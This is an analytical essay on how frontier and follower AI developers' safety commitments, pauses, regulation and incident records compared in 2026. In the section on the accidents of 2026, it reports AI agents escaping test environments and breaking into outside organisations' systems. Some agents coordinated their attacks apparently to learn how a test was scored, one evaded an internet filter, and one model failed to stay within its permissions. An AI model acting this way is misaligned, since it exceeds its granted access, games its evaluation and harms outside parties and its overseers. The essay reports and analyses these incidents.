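Comparing followers with leading labs at equal capability treats the leaders' practices as the standard of care. That standard shifted in 2026, when Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development and agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

### The promise to pause

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic's change is the easiest to trace because the company keeps old versions of its policy online.

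In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, the company promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. It also set out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 protections before they were ready:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers.
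2. If those were not enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete its weights.
3. Anthropic would pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were in place.

The general promise is gone from version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
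|---|---|---|
| Overall promise | No training or deployment of models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone |
| Delay | Pause training until security catches up | Delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all competitors are demonstrably careful and it has yet to match them |
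| Careless competitor | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards | Anthropic starts from a lower level and goes higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by states | Required or expected at the higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
| Automated AI research | A written case that the risk is acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, with no promise of a written case |
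| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards with each deployment | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models that only staff use |

The new promise to delay applies to very few models. GovAI explains that to count as "highly capable," a model would have to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. Even then, a company with a clear lead has to delay only while it keeps that lead.

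Anthropic kept its existing protections and still promises at least its ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. The change affects what it will do about more dangerous models in future, when a pause would matter most. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom without a policy, so the clarification does not restore the promise.

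On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, it dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. A threshold does little to constrain a company that can remove it as its models get close. Anthropic had, however, promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its more capable models, and it published such a report on Opus 4.6 even though it judged the model to be below the threshold.

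Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite:

- It often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
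- One company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. RAND considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

The first reason is weak, because Anthropic had already been applying the safeguards when in doubt and could have continued. The third is stronger, because a promise that can't be kept doesn't protect anyone. But it applies to the most demanding safeguards, and Anthropic could have retained a promise to pause if it hadn't implemented the measures within its reach. GovAI suggests other unconditional promises it could have made, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals.

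GovAI also repeats Anthropic's own point that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching it would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. GovAI's researchers at first disliked the rewrite. But they had already thought a real pause unlikely, and they came to prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

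According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. If GovAI is right that a pause was always unlikely, the old wording made Anthropic look more careful than it was, and comparisons that credited it with a binding promise were too favourable to the leading labs.

By its own account, Anthropic followed the policy's smaller rules fairly well in the first year. It admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The second lapse matters more, though Anthropic thought it posed little risk. Both were departures from Anthropic's own framework, so a developer without a framework would have no lapses of this kind to report.

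### How a follower can lower a leader's standard

Anthropic's old policy had always made some allowance for reckless competitors, and GovAI traces how that allowance grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor on the way to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it was enough for another developer to be passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A footnote in version 2.2 added that the developer's actions must pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, so it might lower its safeguards, but it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

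OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause, which says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In the same update, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, although it had rated its o1 model a medium risk in that category months earlier.

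The evidence on Google DeepMind is less direct. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, because one company's measures achieve much less if others don't adopt them. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* makes the same point about some of its measures. This gives the company a reason to care what competitors do, but it doesn't itself permit weaker safeguards. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless urged the company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, considers it an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement.

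Meta, a follower, weakened one commitment and strengthened others. Meta (2025) wrote that if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The matching sentence in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, refers only to the measures Meta lists for that threshold. But Meta made its thresholds stricter by asking whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a path to catastrophe, rather than "uniquely enable" one, and it added loss of control to the dangers it covers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version more rigorous, which is fair on these points.

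The word "uniquely" had much the same effect as a clause about competitors, because once one developer has released a model that enables an attack, no later model enables it uniquely. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this problem because it uses a 2021 baseline, which competitors cannot change.

One company's carelessness can give others a reason to weaken their own safeguards. Suppose a follower's model gives 80% of would-be attackers the help they need, and a leading lab is considering weaker safeguards that would let 20% of attackers get that help from its own model. Without the follower, this would raise the share of attackers with help from zero to 20%. With the follower, and if the two chances are independent, the share rises only from 80% to 84%, because most of the attackers the lab would help already have what they need. The lab could truthfully call its contribution small. If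 five companies weaken their safeguards this much in turn, each for the same reason, the share reaches 93% (1 − 0.2 × 0.8^5), although none of them adds more than four percentage points.

This reasoning applies only to help that the follower's model can also give. A follower that is several months behind doesn't make it safer for a leading lab to relax the safeguards on its newest model. But two models can exceed the same capability threshold even if one is much more dangerous, so a clause that refers to thresholds could let a leading lab relax its safeguards too much.

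Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions on highly capable models if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such models can show it has contained the risk. If one such competitor publishes nothing, that condition can go unmet. Secrecy among followers could therefore limit a leader's commitments even if the followers were testing thoroughly in private.

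Anthropic made the change because of what competitors, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, might do. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Pressure from other leading labs could lead to the same change even if there were no followers.

### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

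The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and operation in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

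Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the incidents dated back to April, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident.

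The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* adds Meta to the companies that reported such breaches. It also reports a claim by Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese follower Moonshot, got out of a test environment from UK AISI. K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites. Yaron Singer, the firm's chief executive, said the model lacked the necessary guardrails. Neither Moonshot nor UK AISI had commented when the article appeared, so the claim depends on one firm.

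These cases are evidence against assuming that the leading labs are the careful developers. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, it could be a leading lab. Agents from two leading labs broke into outsiders' systems, while K3, according to Frontier Security, only left its test environment. The accidents also happened before any follower had copied the models involved.

### Pauses and withheld models

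The leading labs have also shown restraint. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model could write working exploits for previously unknown flaws, sometimes for less than $50 a run. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

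The US government imposed some of the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so those restrictions are not evidence of either company's caution. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions.

The pauses weaken an argument leading labs have made for conditional promises. In February, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. By the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some work for weeks without waiting for anyone else.

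A two-week pause, though, uses up only about an eighth of a four-month lead, and OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training. Both companies also acted after their agents had broken into other organisations, whereas Anthropic's old promise was to stop before its models could do serious harm. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice, but development continued, and UK AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December.

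Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development more widely, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that every such proposal depends on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms they can verify. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause.

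Followers have made some comparable decisions. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He had reason to present Meta as careful, because he was implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, as long as OpenAI's August pause, though no accident had prompted Z.ai's delay. Moonshot gave up some hacking performance in Kimi K3.1 Pro. But both Chinese companies then released their models' weights, while OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether.

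### Why incident counts cannot rank the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most published incidents, but this doesn't necessarily make them the least careful developers. The count depends on how many risky tests a company runs, how often they go wrong, how many of the accidents it notices, and how many of those become public.

Suppose a leading lab runs 10,000 tests from which an agent could escape, and one in 1,000 ends in an escape. The lab notices eight of the ten escapes and publishes them all. A follower runs 1,000 such tests, and one in 200 ends in an escape. It notices two of the five and publishes one. The leading lab has published eight times as many incidents, although the follower's escape rate is five times as high.

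The number of accidents also depends on what the agents can do. A weak agent may stay inside a badly built test environment because it can't find a way out. A company that never tests hacking can't have an accident during a hacking test, so it would look safer in a ranking by incidents because it left out the tests.

Leading labs do not notice every accident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause, and Anthropic announced its breaches at least three months after the first one. A follower with fewer staff watching its tests might miss more, and one that releases weights can't monitor the copies other people run privately.

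Disclosure also differs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported breaches by their own models, while the claim about K3 came from an outside firm. Meta's framework commits it to updating its published risk assessment if a model is involved in a major incident, a promise that developers with no framework have not made in that form. All four companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey are followers.

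A lack of published accidents is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer has had any. A developer that published each accident with a probability of one in five would have about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of publishing nothing after five accidents, and its public record would then look the same as that of a developer with no accidents.

Outside testers could make a fairer comparison by running different companies' agents in the same sealed environment and reporting how often each escapes. That would remove the differences in testing and disclosure, but it would not measure how well each company supervises its own tests.

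## Why practices differ between developers

Followers could be taking less care for several reasons. They are behind in the race, many have less money, their governments may require less of them, and their leaders may worry less about the risks. Each reason calls for a different remedy. Making tests cheaper, for example, would help a developer that can't afford them but not one that thinks they are pointless.

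### Position in the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI system:

1. Each of n teams has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down.
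4. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

The outcome depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c / (e(n − 1) + 1), up to the maximum of 1. A less capable team therefore takes fewer precautions. Cutting precautions improves its chance of winning, and the extra risk of causing a disaster applies only if it wins, which is unlikely.

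Suppose two teams compete, with µ = 1 and e = 1, so each chooses a safety level of half its capability. The leader has capability 0.8 and chooses 0.4, while the follower has 0.6 and chooses 0.3. The leader wins because its capability minus its safety level is higher (0.4 to 0.3), and its system has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the chance is about 67%. With five teams, it rises to 83%.

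A team that is behind cuts safety when it knows that its capability is low and when taking risks can make up for much of what it lacks. It cuts further if it has more rivals or would mind their success more. Being behind is not enough by itself. In the two-team example, any team with a capability of at least 2 would take full precautions, but the maximum capability, µ, is 1. If µ were 4, a team with a capability of 3 would take full precautions even if its rival had 4.

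If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, again up to 1. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the leader chooses only 0.2, and the follower would have to give up all precautions just to draw level. If the follower's capability were 0.3, the leader could choose 0.5. When neither team knows even its own capability, both choose 0.5, whether ahead or behind. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that this ignorance is the safest condition.

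AI developers know a good deal about each other's capabilities because they publish benchmark scores and outsiders test their models. The version with shared information is therefore probably closer to the real industry. Its main prediction is that a close follower makes leaders less careful. Anthropic and OpenAI both have provisions for relaxing safeguards when a competitor lacks them, which fits that prediction.

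The model is less useful for judging the harm that followers do. In the model, only the first system matters, so a losing team's carelessness has no consequences. Real followers still release their systems, a few months after the leaders. They also compete for customers with each release, whereas the model has a single prize. The model does give a reason to expect weaker developers to take less care, which could be tested by checking whether the followers closest to the leaders are the most careful.

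### Money and staff

Much of the cost of testing is fixed. A developer needs the same biologists and simulated computer networks whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If a full set of tests cost $10 million, it would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company earning $10 billion and 5% at one earning $200 million. We would therefore expect smaller developers to test less than the leading labs, and large ones to test about as much.

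Some people in China's AI industry add that American limits on chip exports make the problem worse. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, where several people argued that laboratories short of computing power have less for testing and are more likely to cut corners. This is plausible, since drawing out everything a model can do takes many long runs. But the people making the argument want the restrictions lifted, and Moonshot found enough computing power to let Kimi K3 work for up to 24 hours on a coding evaluation that made the model look good.

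Chinese developers also earn little from text services at home, according to Graylin and colleagues, and depend increasingly on foreign customers. If those customers asked for safety test results, developers could have a commercial reason to pay for testing.

Lack of money does not explain Alibaba's safety practices well. Alibaba is one of the world's largest technology companies, yet its overall grade from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is almost the same as that of the far smaller Z.ai, and both received an F for risk assessment. Meta and xAI can also afford large testing teams. A small budget could explain why a developer runs no laboratory trials with human volunteers, but not why it does not publish a safety framework or the results of tests it has already run, because both cost little.

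### Which laws apply to which followers

American state measures such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 focus on the developers of the most advanced models. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027, so companies did not yet have to comply with it when FLI gathered evidence for its 2026 grades.

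California's threshold seems to leave out every Chinese follower. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October had crossed 10^26 operations, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. As algorithms improve, a developer can match an older model with less computing power, so a fixed threshold is more likely to miss followers than leaders.

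The EU's AI Act applies more broadly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The law covers foreign developers that put such a model on the European market, and releasing the weights does not exempt them. Their duties include evaluating the model, testing it with simulated attacks, protecting it against theft and reporting serious incidents. The largest Chinese models are above the EU threshold, according to Epoch AI's figures. But developers must give most of the information about this work to regulators rather than the public, so even full compliance might not improve a company's public record.

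| Rules | What brings a developer under them | Main duties | Followers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on new models and serious incidents; publish a framework if revenue is above $500 million | Probably Meta and xAI |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar size and revenue thresholds | Publish a framework and report serious incidents, from January 2027 | Probably Meta and xAI |
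| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Offering a model in the EU that used more than 10^25 operations | Evaluate, attack and secure the model; report serious incidents | Mistral, Meta, xAI and the largest Chinese developers, for models above the threshold that they offer in the EU |
| China's rules on generative AI | Offering a service to the Chinese public | Pass a security assessment and register algorithms | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai |
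| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Nothing, because it is guidance | None that bind | None directly |
| China's draft export controls | Exporting the core technology of a very large or highly ranked model | Obtain a licence; register exports in the meantime | Moonshot and Alibaba by model size, and possibly others by ranking |

China's binding rules apply mainly to services and their output, and Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese authorities still focus on information security and political content. Under these rules, Chinese developers would likely test their models, but mostly for non-catastrophic risks, as DeepSeek did in its safety report on R1.

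### China's framework of September 2026

China's official guidance goes much further than its binding rules. The country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the national internet regulator (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Research institutes and companies helped draft the framework.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that it might develop faster than people can foresee and control. Preventing loss of control is part of one of the framework's five principles. The committee also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

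An appendix covers AI agents. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean analysis, developers should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve high-risk actions. Operators who retire an agent should withdraw its credentials and stop any processes still running. These are sensible precautions against the kind of accident OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2026.

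The committee's list of dangers is much broader than a leading lab's. OhmyNews reports that it includes the catastrophic risks that concern Americans, but also threats to China's ideological security, "information cocoons" in which people see only what they already agree with, and damage to cultural diversity. The framework also lists other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk, because they can cut off supplies. A Chinese company could therefore work hard on "AI safety" without running any of the tests that leading labs mean by the term.

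The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the framework's previous version as non-binding but said it might preview technical standards and regulations. Version 3.0 also consists of principles and guidelines. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that three Chinese agencies issued a policy in May 2026 telling developers to get better at detecting and stopping agents that misbehave. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. If that standard resembles the framework, Chinese developers may face binding rules on runaway agents before any on help with biological weapons.

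### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk, a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights or other core technology if the model met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
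- It ranks among the world's top ten on a public evaluation.

Four Chinese models already exceeded two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. None of the three conditions involves testing whether the model is dangerous. The ranking condition could even discourage developers from making their models safer, because a top-ten place for safety would count and could mean that the developer needs a licence.

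China's commerce ministry said the planned export controls were for safety, because hostile groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on large models are primarily meant to protect intellectual property. The motive matters little if the controls keep dangerous weights from attackers, but they may not. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source exports could get automatic licences. If officials routinely approve such exports, open-weight releases will continue much as before.

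ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives developers a reason to hurry. The ministries are taking comments until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). During that period, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is over the two-trillion limit. But it had released K3 on a similarly short schedule in July, so the timing is only weak evidence that the draft rules made any difference. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies, though it isn't clear how officials will apply this to weights that anyone can download.

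### Beliefs about the risk

Company leaders who think catastrophic risk is far-fetched see testing for it as a waste of money. Mistral is the clearest example among the fast followers. Its leaders play down the risks, and the Future of Life Institute found that the company had not set out any plan for controlling advanced AI.

Chinese views on AI safety vary more than Western debate often assumes. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and that laboratories pay little attention to the risk of losing control of AI. Developers generally treat safety as compliance with rules. But Paul Triolo, another contributor to the same collection, has seen a marked change since 2025. He describes a growing network of Chinese organisations that evaluate advanced models, and considers Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety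 at the conference groundbreaking. Both accounts can be true, because the institutes doing most of this research are separate from the laboratories and regulators that release or approve models.

Chinese officials now talk openly about losing control of AI. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman calling for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control". Two weeks earlier, according to Outlook India, a senior official at China's internet regulator had warned about models that break out of test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

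Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argues on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. Brian Tse of Concordia AI makes a milder version of this argument in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

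This is good evidence against the claim that China ignores AI risk, but it is a weaker defence of Chinese developers, because a government can worry about a danger without requiring companies to test for it. In its advice to Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the Future of Life Institute criticises relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity". A company that does so will be only as careful as the guidance requires, though this reliance also means that new rules could change Chinese testing quickly. In a sign of independent effort, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has recruited researchers for a team that investigates the risks of more capable systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

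Schaefer also thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's tolerance of open weights. She expects China would restrict access rather than share what happened, as it did with COVID-19. That would make some releases safer but give other countries less warning.

### Cases that separate the explanations

Mistral has the lowest grade of the nine companies, although it is subject to the EU's rules, which are broader than California's. European law has not been enough to produce good public evidence of safety at Mistral. The company's size could explain why it runs fewer tests, but it hardly explains why Mistral failed to publish the framework it promised in Seoul. Its leaders' beliefs are a better explanation. The reviewers knew about those beliefs when they graded the company, so the grade is not fully independent evidence. But Mistral failed five of the six domains, including risk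 assessment, and the leaders' beliefs are directly relevant to only one or two of them.

xAI is harder to explain. It is American, keeps its flagship closed, and has enough money to train some of the largest models. Grok 4 was one of the most capable models in the world at launch, so the race model would predict more care than xAI showed. Nor is Elon Musk, who runs the company, indifferent to AI risk. CNA lists him among the executives who called for slower development in September 2026. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and gave the company a failing grade.

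A leader who fears AI may still cut precautions if he distrusts his rivals. The race model represents this distrust as a high value of e. With two teams and a capability of 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 1 lowers the safety level a team chooses from 0.53 to 0.4, even though its view of how bad a disaster would be stays the same. Whether anyone at xAI reasons this way is a guess, but the example shows that concern about AI risk doesn't reliably lead to careful testing.

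Meta and xAI operate under much the same American laws, but Meta's grade rose while xAI's fell. Both companies published fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. This suggests that law can get a company to write a framework, but that the testing behind it depends more on the company. Meta's improvement also fits the race model, since Meta was catching up with the leaders. However, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta undermined its reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which discourages people who know about problems from speaking up.

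Z.ai and DeepSeek are both Chinese developers that release open weights and have the same regulators, but Z.ai scored 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.47. The Future of Life Institute attributes Z.ai's grade largely to China's regulatory environment, but that can't explain why DeepSeek scored lower. Z.ai is more open about its work and has some arrangements for responding to incidents. It also has more reason to reassure foreign customers. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai sells its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, while Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model.

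Z.ai's advantage is limited, since it comes from other domains and both companies got an F for risk assessment. Chinese law may help explain why neither had documented tests of whether its models would help with weapons, while customers and management explain some of the rest. Z.ai published its hacking results for GLM-5.3 after those grades, which suggests that a Chinese developer can start publishing dangerous-capability results before the law requires it.

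OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows how a company can keep its safety practices when it changes how it releases a model. OpenAI already had a framework, specialists, and biology and hacking tests before it tested gpt-oss through malicious fine-tuning, so testing one more model cost it less than it would have cost a developer starting from nothing. This fits the idea that testing has high fixed costs.

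The cases suggest several causes. Law affects which documents companies write and which dangers they test for, and the choices of individual companies explain much of the variation among followers in the same country. Competitive position and money probably also matter, but neither explains xAI's practices. There are only a handful of companies, and several causes change at once, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributes.

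### The leading labs' commercial interest

Leading labs have a financial reason to describe their cheaper rivals as careless, because customers who can download a model nearly as good as Claude or GPT may stop paying for either. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI reportedly now supports a bill to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

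Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that the labs' positions are vulnerable and that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the labs' calls for a slowdown "very suspicious". Both accept that the labs' safety concerns are also genuine. Chinese state media, which have an obvious interest of their own, go further and describe the calls as a plan to preserve American dominance.

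A company can have a selfish reason for saying something true. The useful test is to look at the evidence that doesn't come from companies with a stake in the claim.

| Finding | Who produced it | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Few followers document tests for dangerous capabilities | FLI, SemiAnalysis and RAND | None sells a competing model; FLI campaigns on AI risk |
| Followers' models average lower on refusing harmful requests | Stanford University | No competing commercial model |
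| GLM-5.2 built exploits without refusing | CAISI and SaferAI | CAISI serves the US government; SaferAI is a non-profit |
| Kimi K3 readily helped with hacking tasks | UK AISI and CAISI | Government bodies, one of them outside the US |
| Jailbreaks worked more often on DeepSeek's model than on rivals' | DeepSeek | DeepSeek had reason to hide it |
| Simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards | Anthropic | Competes with Z.ai |

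Only the last of these findings depends on a leading lab. Leaving out that finding would remove much of the evidence on GLM-5.3's safeguards, and leaving out Anthropic's other tests would also weaken the claim that GLM-5.3 matched Claude Mythos Preview. Even without both, the broader evidence that followers document less testing would hardly change.

Organisations without a commercial interest can still share the leading labs' outlook. FLI's judgements deserve some scepticism for that reason, but its panel of seven includes Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and it describes inadequate safety as a global rather than regional problem. CAISI has a national interest in making American models look good, but it also published results favourable to GLM-5.2, which suggests that it was not trying only to discredit followers.

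The conflict of interest matters more when the leading labs propose a remedy. Evidence that Z.ai tests too little supports requiring it to test more, but does not by itself support banning its models or denying it chips. Those measures would protect the leading labs' revenue whether or not they made anyone safer. A rule requiring every developer above a certain capability level to test for the same dangers would also apply to the leading labs.
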